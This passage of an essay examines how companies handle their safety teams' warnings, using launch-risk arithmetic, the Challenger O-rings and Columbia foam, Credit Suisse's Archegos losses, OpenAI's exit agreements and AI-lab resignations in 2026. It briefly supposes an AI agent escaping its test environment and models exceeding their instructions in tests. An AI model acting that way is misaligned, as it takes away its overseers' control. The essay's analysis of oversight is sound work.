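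The team's all-clears are informative too. Of the 76.5 launches it doesn't flag, only 0.5 are faulty, or about 0.65 per cent. A flagged launch is about 29 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one. Management can easily forget this after four false alarms in a row. Any four successive warnings have a 43 per cent chance of all being false.

The manager might tell the team to warn her only when it is surer. Suppose it then flags 70 per cent of the faulty launches and 10 per cent of the sound ones, so that 27 per cent of its warnings are correct. In every 100 launches, she avoids 10.5 delays, but one more faulty launch goes ahead. The change is worthwhile only if that faulty launch does less harm than 10.5 delays. If she judges the team by the share of its warnings that prove correct, she will prefer the new policy even when a fault could be catastrophic.

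### What an uneventful launch proves

Real executives seldom find out which warnings were false alarms. They see only that they launched and nothing happened. If each launch carries an independent 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of ten launches without a disaster is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. Suppose an executive first thinks it equally likely that the team is right about the 2 per cent risk and that there is no risk. After ten uneventful launches, she should still give the team a 45 per cent chance of being right. If the team is right, it takes about 150 launches for the probability of a clean record to fall to 5 per cent.

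Two per cent is close to the loss rate of NASA's Space Shuttle, which had two losses in its first 113 flights. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, and 87 missions without a major accident followed before the loss of Columbia, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). With a 2 per cent risk on each flight, there was a 62 per cent chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would succeed, so their success was weak evidence that the risk was lower. An AI company's record of successful launches is even weaker evidence, because each launch usually involves a different and more capable model.

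A safety team may also lose credibility when management heeds its warning. If management delays a launch to repair a fault and the launch then goes safely, nobody sees the accident the repair may have prevented, and the delay can look wasted. The team can partly protect itself by using the delay to establish whether the fault was real.

People seem to feel safer after a lucky escape than the odds justify. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They asked people to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck, and the lucky manager was rated about as highly as the successful one. In a second experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier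 option more often.

People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied this using hazards such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't occurred took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost occurred were more careful. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and does no damage, it would therefore help for the safety team to explain what part luck played. Otherwise the report could count against the team, since AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* argues that near misses look like false alarms to most people until something bad happens.

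It is less certain that false alarms themselves make people stop listening. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common, which suggests that some residents had stopped taking shelter. Dow and Cutter (1998) found little sign of this effect in hurricane evacuations in the Carolinas. Neither study involved executives, who can question the people warning them but may also lose far more by acting on a false alarm than someone who shelters from a tornado for an evening.

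### The O-rings

The Shuttle accidents show in unusual detail how managers got used to a warning. Each booster rocket came in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure, although the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either (*Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986).

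Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981. The designers had expected no damage, but NASA and Thiokol responded by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. On a flight in April 1985, the main seal in one joint never closed, and the gas reached and eroded the backup seal.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had solved the problem or could explain why it wouldn't recur on the next flight. He waived it for every flight that followed, six times in a row before Challenger's last mission. NASA's rules required his office to tell the managers of the whole Shuttle programme about the constraint, but they never learned of it.

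Mulloy could block a launch under the constraint, but he was also responsible for getting the boosters ready. He took the constraint to mean that he had to present the latest data and show that the damage was within past experience. Whenever a damaged O-ring survived a flight, that damage became part of past experience, so worse damage on one flight made the test easier to pass on later ones.

Thiokol's own engineers grew more alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president, Robert Lund, that a failed joint could kill the crew, and asked for a team dedicated to fixing the joint. Thiokol set one up in August. By October Boisjoly was complaining that management didn't support the team, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Thiokol's managers could truthfully say they had taken the advice, but the engineers still lacked the help they needed to carry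 it out.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the coldest they had been on any previous flight. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26 degrees. George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said the advice appalled him, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could in effect have stopped the flight.

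Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol changed its recommendation, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

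Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it wasn't. Lund agreed, and said he should have noticed the reversal. Such a reversal can decide by itself whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the seal will fail. The launch is called off if he has to be 95 per cent sure that the seal will hold, but goes ahead if he has to be 95 per cent sure that it will fail. The same is true for any estimate between 5 and 95 per cent.

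The engineers also had better evidence than they used. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to, and the managers saw no link between temperature and damage because they looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. Poor analysis, as well as pressure from managers, therefore helped to defeat the warning.

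Nobody had told the most senior officials about the engineers' objection, so they did not strictly overrule it. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, questions the Commission's emphasis on bad communication. Mulloy, Hardy and Thiokol's managers had all heard the warning, so better communication would have helped only if it had taken the decision to someone else.

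### The safety staff who were not in the room

These warnings came from engineers who worked on the rockets. NASA had a separate safety staff, but nobody invited them to the telephone conference, and they had no representative on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Rogers Commission was surprised to realise, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

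The safety staff were badly placed to help in any case. NASA's chief engineer was in overall charge of safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and maintenance, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of the office that checked the hardware reported to the director who oversaw its development. NASA had also let its safety workforce shrink after declaring the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, as flights became more frequent.

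The safety staff could still collect reports of faults, rate how serious a part's failure would be and look for trends, but they didn't do this well. More than half the missions from the 10th to the 25th had O-ring damage or leaks in the main joints, but nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran Marshall's office, said afterwards that the pattern would have been obvious if his staff had put the data together. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its project offices to report most safety problems to the Shuttle programme's managers. The head of safety at the Johnson Space Center had submitted that change.

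NASA first weakened its safety office, and the office's poor work then gave managers little reason to consult it. A company that cuts its safety team and complains about the quality of the team's warnings could end up in the same position.

### The foam

Pieces of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank on most flights, although the design did not allow for this. The pieces had only ever damaged heat-resistant tiles, which NASA had expected to replace anyway, so managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, they gave the problem a lower status than similar earlier cases. They later postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's next flight.

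On that flight, in January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers at several NASA centres began to investigate without waiting for orders, and some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department for the breach of procedure. They then asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, but didn't explain how. This required showing that the damage was dangerous, which the engineers couldn't do without the pictures.

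Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission management team, repeatedly said that foam wasn't a safety issue. She was also due to manage launch integration for a later flight that this one could delay. The engineers left the need for better pictures out of their next presentation, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes them as demoralised by then. A manager summarised their analysis aloud for Ham's team and left out the uncertainties. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

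Columbia investigators found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one booster engineers had written before Challenger. NASA's engineers may have learned to keep quiet, or they may have believed that foam was harmless. The lack of memos fits both explanations, but either way managers had fewer warnings to overrule.

By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA's safety staff were not much stronger than in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA had created a headquarters safety office after Challenger, but without the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which answered to the centre's director. One person held at least three safety posts. NASA changed the arrangements again after Columbia.

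### Was nobody to blame?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of these decisions in her 1996 book on Challenger. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from the safety standard because nothing bad has yet followed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists the causes as production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. On this account, managers judged one flight at a time, under procedures that let them count earlier damage as experience. Each decision seemed reasonable to them, and they were not knowingly gambling with lives.

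The Columbia inquiry explained both accidents in this way. It rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because someone playing roulette knows he may be about to die. But *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter containing this explanation, so the inquiry's agreement isn't independent support for her view.

The main criticism of Vaughan's reading is that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody seems to have decided anything. The Rogers Commission collected much evidence that fits this criticism. Ray objected to the joint from the beginning, Boisjoly predicted a catastrophe in writing, and Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. Mulloy knew about the damage and signed the waivers.

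In December 1985, NASA even asked Thiokol to close the O-ring problem in the system that tracked unsolved faults. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the letter requesting closure, knew that his colleagues were still trying to solve the problem. When the Commission asked why he had written the letter, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Asking to close a problem that engineers were still trying to solve is hard to describe as a gradual change in what people saw as normal.

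Other evidence favours Vaughan, because even the dissenters had accepted some damage. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying in ordinary temperatures. Allan McDonald, who argued for a delay the night before the launch, had asked NASA seven weeks earlier to close the O-ring problem. Vaughan's account explains how the standard had slipped before that night's call, but it doesn't explain why Lund changed his mind, which is better explained by pressure from particular managers. The Columbia inquiry, too, insisted that individuals remained responsible for what they did.

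NASA's managers stopped launching, sometimes for months, when they found faulty wiring or cracks in a part whose failure could clearly destroy the Shuttle. But they classed O-rings and foam as routine dangers rather than serious ones. An AI executive could make the same mistake while sincerely citing the launches she has delayed as evidence that she takes safety seriously. If she knows that models sometimes exceed their instructions in tests, and the first few cases did no harm, she may treat the next one as known behaviour without asking whether it is worse.

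### When a warning feels like an accusation

A safety warning often implies that somebody senior has made a mistake. *Keep your mouth shut until I feel good* reports two experiments, with 269 and 208 people, on how leaders respond to an employee's idea in a workplace scenario. Leaders who felt that the idea threatened their competence were more likely to reject it, partly because they came to think that the idea was unhelpful and that the employee lacked credibility. The effect was weaker among leaders who had been in a good mood beforehand.

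If executives react the same way, their low opinion of a safety team may reflect how its warnings make them feel as much as how often the team is right. An executive who approved a training method has more to lose from a report on its dangers than one who inherited it. However, the experiments used written scenarios, and a real executive also has to consider the consequences of being wrong.

Burris (2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to adopt the challengers' ideas. Safety staff can't avoid this by supporting every launch, because finding faults is their job. But they can sometimes present a fault along with a safeguard and the date it will be ready, which gives the executive a way to release the model. If they only list what she got wrong, they invite her to defend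 herself.

How the team treats the executive also affects whether she listens. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports five studies with 1,599 people on what happens when an adviser shows trust in the person he advises. In the first, an adviser had 10 points, worth a chance of real money, and could give his partner all of them or one. The researchers tripled whatever he gave, and the partner would decide at the end how much to return, so giving all 10 showed that he trusted the partner to be fair.

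The partner then looked at a grid of 400 coloured cells for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. The adviser, who had seen the grid for eight seconds, recommended an answer. When the two disagreed, partners switched to the adviser's answer 62.5 per cent of the time if the adviser had trusted them and 37.6 per cent if the adviser had not, although this trust had no bearing on how well the adviser could count coloured cells.

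The partners may simply have been grateful for the money, since a trusting adviser gave them 30 points and a distrusting one gave them 3. But in a later study people responded similarly to advisers who had shown trust in somebody else, so gratitude probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Trust also made people rely too much on poor advice. An executive who likes her safety team may therefore accept its false alarms along with its good warnings, so she has reason to keep checking its evidence.

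### How distrust could feed itself

These findings suggest a loop in which a team that management keeps refusing becomes guarded, as in the coding-agent example, and shows the executives that it doesn't trust them. The executives would then find the team less persuasive and refuse it more often.

The loop could occur even if the executives judged every warning fairly. In the earlier example, the team's warnings are right 19 per cent of the time. If the team begins to exaggerate and flags 40 per cent of the sound launches instead of 20, only about 11 per cent of its warnings are right. The figure is also about 11 per cent if the team instead becomes discouraged and finds 45 per cent of the serious faults rather than 90. If both happen, it falls to 5.6 per cent, hardly better than the 5 per cent for a launch picked at random, and an executive who undervalued the team at the start would now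 have an accurate view of it. The harm would then have to be 18 times the loss from a delay, rather than five, for heeding a warning to be worthwhile.

Some links have better evidence than others. In Treffenstädt's study, advisers who were ignored resented their partners but kept up their effort, so having its advice refused may not make a team search less. Haran and Weisel showed that distrust makes an adviser less persuasive, but only among strangers who had just met. Nobody seems to have tested whether executives can see a safety team's distrust, or whether they would mind the distrust if the team brought strong evidence.

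Nobody has tested the whole loop. Researchers would have to follow the same safety teams and executives through many launches, recording what each side believed before every warning and whether the danger later proved real. They would also need to include teams that management usually heeds, because a team can become careless even if it has never been overruled. Companies hold most of these records, and NASA's became public only after fatal accidents.

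## How do pay, careers and competition shape the relationship?

An executive may trust her safety team and still overrule it, because launching on time does more for her career than being careful. Everyone can see whether she met the date. If she delays and the launch then goes well, she has missed a target and can't prove that the delay achieved anything. Even if each launch is risky, her record will probably stay clean for a while, and she may have left the job by the time a disaster happens.

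Investors also expect launches. Clark (2025) reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* that current and former employees planned to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. About a year earlier, a CNBC article carried by Newsio had put the company's value at over $80 billion. Postponing a launch just before such a sale could lower the price for everyone selling, including the safety researchers.

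Competition can lead executives at two rival companies to overrule their safety teams even when both would rather wait. If both companies delay by four weeks, neither loses customers to the other, but a company that delays alone probably does.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains how a company can become less safe without ever rewarding carelessness. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also affects which tasks they focus on. In the paper's opening example, teachers paid by test results may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

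Suppose an engineering manager divides her week between shipping a model and looking for faults in it. Each task is worth the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hours add the most value. On a fixed salary she works 32 hours and doesn't mind how she splits them, so she does as the company asks and spends 16 on each. Each task is then worth 4, and the total is 8.

The company can measure shipping but not the disasters she prevents, so it offers a bonus for shipping. She now works 36 hours and spends all of them on shipping, which is worth 6. Although she is working longer, the total value of her work to the company has fallen by a quarter. But the value of her shipping, which is all the company can measure, has risen from 4 to 6, so it will probably think the bonus is working.

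In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes for the same person's attention. A fixed salary can be best even when the company can measure some of the work well. My example exaggerates the problem, since a manager who worried about accidents would keep looking for faults even without a bonus, and finding some faults early speeds up shipping.

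They also recommend putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. An AI company does roughly this when it gives product managers launch targets and pays safety researchers a salary. But the workers in their model don't need each other's permission. At an AI company, someone with a launch target may decide whether to act on what the researchers find, so she still has to choose between shipping and safety, even though the company meant to put them in separate jobs.

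### Ethics staff at technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people whose job was to make AI products more responsible. The researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most had worked on ethics at large technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The study predates most of the events at OpenAI described earlier and concerns fairness more than catastrophic risk.

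Product teams were mostly friendly, but they had products to launch. Morgan, a former ethics worker (all interviewees' names are pseudonyms), said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company.

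Companies also tended to judge employees by metrics such as revenue and monthly users, so work that delayed a launch could hurt someone's chances of promotion. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Some ethics workers tried to invent their own metrics, and engineers then asked what score they had to reach. A score might make fairness one of the engineers' targets, but if Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, the engineers would probably then neglect whatever the score left out.

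Because their companies gave them little authority, the ethics workers relied on tact and personal relationships. Frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships; James, for example, had three bosses in three months. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky. Sam, who had since moved to a non-profit, said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Dave had started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing to protect him. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

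Many people declined to be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore leave out the most frightened employees, but it may also leave out contented ones who saw no reason to talk. Because of these gaps, the interviews are poor evidence of how common the pressure is, though they are good evidence of how it works.

### Shares, computing power and job offers

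A safety researcher who owns shares in her company gets richer when its value rises. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and delaying a launch would cost it $5 billion. The delay would let it fix a fault that has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, which would halve the company's value and do $1 trillion of harm to the public. The expected loss from launching without the fix is $2.5 billion for the shareholders and $10 billion for the public. Shareholders, including the researcher, would therefore do better financially if the company launched, even though a delay would be better for the world overall.

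If the researcher has $2 million in shares, she gains only about $10,000 on average from the launch. That is probably too little to make her hide a fault she believes is real, though it might affect how she judges one she is unsure about.

As the company's value grows, a safety researcher with unearned shares has more to lose if she annoys management enough to lose her job. Suppose the company granted her $1 million in shares when it was worth $80 billion, and she has earned half of them. Once the company is worth $500 billion, the other half has grown from $500,000 to about $3 million, ignoring dilution by new shares. She loses that half if she resigns or management dismisses her.

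A good offer from another company gives a safety researcher some protection. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. A manager who wants to keep such a researcher has a reason to listen to her, but if she leaves, the company also loses the person most willing to object.

A safety researcher who stays at a company depends on management for computing power and access to unreleased models. This dependence can cause serious conflict, as it did when the Superalignment team disputed the computing power it had been promised. A researcher who needs processors next quarter may avoid a project that would embarrass the person who allocates them.

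### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also threatened vested equity, the shares employees had already earned. Vox reported that the papers barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024).

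Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then obtained documents containing such terms that he and other senior executives had signed, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. His signature makes his account harder to believe, though it doesn't prove he had read every clause.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it unless it also bound OpenAI, according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered most former employees.

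OpenAI also controlled when employees could sell their shares, because the shares don't trade on a stock exchange and employees have relied on sales the company arranges. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current ones up to $10 million. OpenAI had excluded people who went to work for competitors. In June 2024 it promised to let them take part like other former employees, and not to force anyone to sell their shares back, according to a CNBC article carried by Newsio (2024). Current employees would still have priority if there were too few buyers. That December, Fortune (2024) noted that Dario Amodei and two other leaders of Anthropic might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

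Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat could have kept former employees quiet. Someone with $3 million in vested shares who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing them for speaking publicly would have faced an expected loss of $300,000. The reported terms covered criticism after leaving, so they didn't directly stop anyone from giving a warning inside the company. But an executive has less to fear from rejecting a warning if the person who gave it can't talk about it later. Nobody knows how many former employees stayed silent because of the threat.

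In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise people who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns in good faith and allows anonymous reports. Such a rule is easier to enforce when an employee is dismissed than when a manager quietly passes them over for promotion.

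### What risk staff learned at Credit Suisse

Banks are a useful comparison because their risk staff set numerical limits, so outsiders can see when managers ignored them. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when the investment firm Archegos Capital Management defaulted. A committee of the bank's directors and an outside law firm produced Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) after interviewing more than 80 current and former employees.

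Credit Suisse financed Archegos's large bets on a few shares and held a deposit, called margin, against losses. In 2019 Archegos asked for a lower margin, arguing that another bank charged less. Credit Suisse cut the margin on one kind of trade from an average of 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent. It kept the right to demand more if Archegos's positions grew too large, but when they did, managers didn't demand it because they feared losing the client.

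Risk staff tracked two estimates of what the bank might lose. Potential exposure was the possible loss if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the least likely outcomes, and had a limit of $20 million. The stress test figure was the loss in a market fall, and had a limit of $250 million.

| Date | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was over ten times its limit | Managers said they were comfortable with the margin |
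| August 2020 | Potential exposure was nearly $530 million, and the stress test showed almost three and a half times its limit | Risk staff agreed to use a milder stress test |
| September 2020 | The milder test still showed nearly twice the limit | A new oversight committee set no deadline |
| Early 2021 | Archegos was still over both limits | Risk staff raised them to $50 million and $500 million |
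| March 2021 | Archegos's positions at the bank had reached about $20 billion | The committee planned to ask for $250 million if talks stalled, and the bank then paid Archegos $2.4 billion in excess margin |

The bank had also weakened the team that managed risk inside the business. After the team's head died in February 2020, managers replaced him with a salesman who had dealt with Archegos for years. Less experienced people replaced analysts who left, which one witness called "juniorization". An analyst in the separate credit risk department complained to his supervisor that everyone he trusted to have a backbone had gone. The supervisor agreed that the business's risk team was managing Archegos badly, but when the two raised the problem with that team, it said it was making progress.

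In February 2021, software engineers calculated that applying the bank's rules for Archegos's other trades to these ones would require $3 billion more margin. The former salesman asked for looser rules, which lowered the figure to about $1.3 billion. Investigators found no evidence that he had told the risk department about the $3 billion figure.

The behaviour of risk staff gives some idea of what they had come to believe, though investigators didn't measure this. The credit risk department began to argue for exceptions on Archegos's behalf, warning that a sudden increase in margin could cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship", an argument managers could have made themselves. Risk staff had also stopped trusting the potential exposure figure after the bank changed the calculation. But the analyst who had complained still warned in February 2021 that Archegos might hold the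 same shares through other banks, and his department asked for the committee to discuss the client again. Repeated refusals seem to have changed the department's arguments more than this analyst's willingness to speak up.

An earlier loss hadn't made the bank take warnings much more seriously either. In March 2020 it lost $214 million on another client, Malachite, which had brought in only $6.9 million over the whole relationship. The bank created the oversight committee in response. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, but not again for nearly six months.

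The directors had some interest in blaming people below them, and Archegos probably deceived the bank about its positions. But the danger was mainly to Credit Suisse itself, so its managers had a stronger financial reason to heed warnings than AI executives do when most of the harm would fall on the public. They still put the client's business ahead of the warnings. BNN Bloomberg reported that the bank later removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. The recovered pay was about 1.3 per cent of the loss.

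### Would different pay help?

Paying executives a bonus for avoiding accidents would mostly reward luck. Suppose an executive gets $100,000 for each year without a disaster, and by taking more care she can reduce the annual risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. She would collect the bonus 98 per cent of the time without the extra care, which raises her expected pay by only $1,000.

The company could offer more, but then luck would play a larger part in her pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus tied to a single measure imposes a cost of

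½rb²v,

where r is how much the employee dislikes risk, b is the bonus per unit of measured performance, and v is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the bonus rate therefore quadruples this cost.

A company can instead hold back part of the launch bonus for several years and cancel it after an accident, so that even an executive who has changed jobs could lose it. This is probably better than an annual safety bonus, though the amount would be tiny compared with the harm a dangerous model could do.

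The usual objection to paying safety staff for warnings is that they will produce more false alarms. If the company pays for every warning, they almost certainly will. It could instead pay a researcher R for each correct warning and deduct P for each false alarm. If p is the chance that her warning is correct, she gains by giving it when

pR > (1 − p)P.

If R is nine times P, she gains by giving any warning with more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If R equals P, she gains only if the chance is above 50 per cent, which would discourage many useful warnings about rare disasters. So in principle a company can choose how many false alarms to tolerate.

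Somebody has to decide which warnings were correct, and an uneventful launch seldom shows whether one was. An executive who also controls the launch shouldn't make that decision. Paying for warnings works better when anyone can check the fault, as with the security hole for which OpenAI paid Hacktron. But if a company paid its own researchers only for such faults, they would have less reason to study a worrying tendency that they couldn't yet demonstrate.

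Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument supports giving safety staff fixed pay, with no bonus that depends on launches. The company could also replace some of their shares with cash, though researchers who expect the shares to rise sixfold may want a lot of cash in exchange. Reducing the executive's launch bonus may do more good, and the company could do it without measuring safety, but her shares and the pressure from rivals would still give her reasons to launch.

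A protected budget would make the safety team less dependent on management's goodwill. It would have to be more precise than OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team, for instance by guaranteeing a set amount of computing power each quarter that the team can use without asking. Some of that power might sit idle while product teams wait for processors. A budget would also only help the team find dangers, and management could still fail to act on them. Credit Suisse's engineers had already calculated that Archegos should put up another $3 billion, and a larger budget would not have made anyone at the bank ask for the money.

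## What changes when safety staff take their concerns outside?

Safety researchers can leave the company or tell somebody outside it if management won't act on their findings. The economist Albert Hirschman compared such responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what people do when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change things (voice). Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people delay leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

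Hirschman thought that management listens more to people who could leave, but that they lose this influence once they go, and that those who care most tend to go first. Suppose four members of a ten-person team would object to a risky release. If three of them resign after management overrules them, only one objector remains, and their replacements may not know that anyone objected.

OpenAI lost staff in a similar way in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. At least four of the eight appear not to have signed the letter in which 95 per cent of employees demanded Altman's reinstatement the previous November, so OpenAI lost people who had already shown they would disagree with the majority.

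Hirschman also saw that leaving an organization doesn't always protect people from the harm it does. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone can't escape that danger by resigning. She therefore has a reason to keep speaking out after she leaves, or to stay longer than she would at another kind of firm.

Safety staff who stay and object internally can become easy to ignore. Hirschman drew on an account of officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Johnson's government. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, which soothed the doubters' consciences and made their opinions predictable and easy to discount. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Tomek Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.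 That freedom is worth having, but management gives up little by granting it if nothing changes in response to what people say.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February. In his letter, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, and he applied the criticism to himself and to society. He didn't describe a particular warning that management had rejected.

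Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. She objected to the company's plan to make money from advertising in ChatGPT, because people had confided in the chatbot and advertisers could use those confidences to manipulate them.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so his job was to build models, not test them for dangers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's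 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

Management may have turned down advice from any of these three people, but none gave that as the reason for leaving. Their resignations suggest broad disagreement with their employers but are weak evidence about how often executives overrule warnings.

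Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his OpenAI shares, though, and at a Stanford event in November he agreed that they were "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. His interviewer thought this might damage his credibility, but the shares could equally support it, since Coxon would lose money if investors believed what he says about OpenAI.

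His departure also prompted remaining staff to speak publicly, which is not what one would expect from Hirschman's argument about lost voice. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. Saying this is easier at Anthropic than at most companies because its executives also say that AI is dangerous. Neither man was publicly contesting a decision to release a particular model.

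### A letter that executives could agree with

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. Jasmine Wang, who signed it as an OpenAI employee, described it as a request to the US government. She put the total at 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at such companies. If her total is right, about 28 per cent of the signatures (394) came from OpenAI.

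Hindustan Times reports that after Coxon resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research, a term Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining. Both chief executives were using the term within two months of their employees jointly taking concerns outside the companies.

The executives had less reason to resist this request than an ordinary warning, because a rule that made every company wait would remove the risk of delaying alone. An executive could sincerely support such a rule even after refusing her own team's request for a delay. Her support would show that she dislikes the race, but not how she will respond to the next warning while the race continues.

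Coxon, more cynically, told his Stanford audience that the companies pay "lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, the threat to leave does give employees' objections more weight, as Hirschman expected, but executives can respond with talk instead of slowing down. However, Coxon is inferring the executives' motives, and OpenAI had paused some training before either chief executive endorsed pacing.

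### The three dismissals at OpenAI

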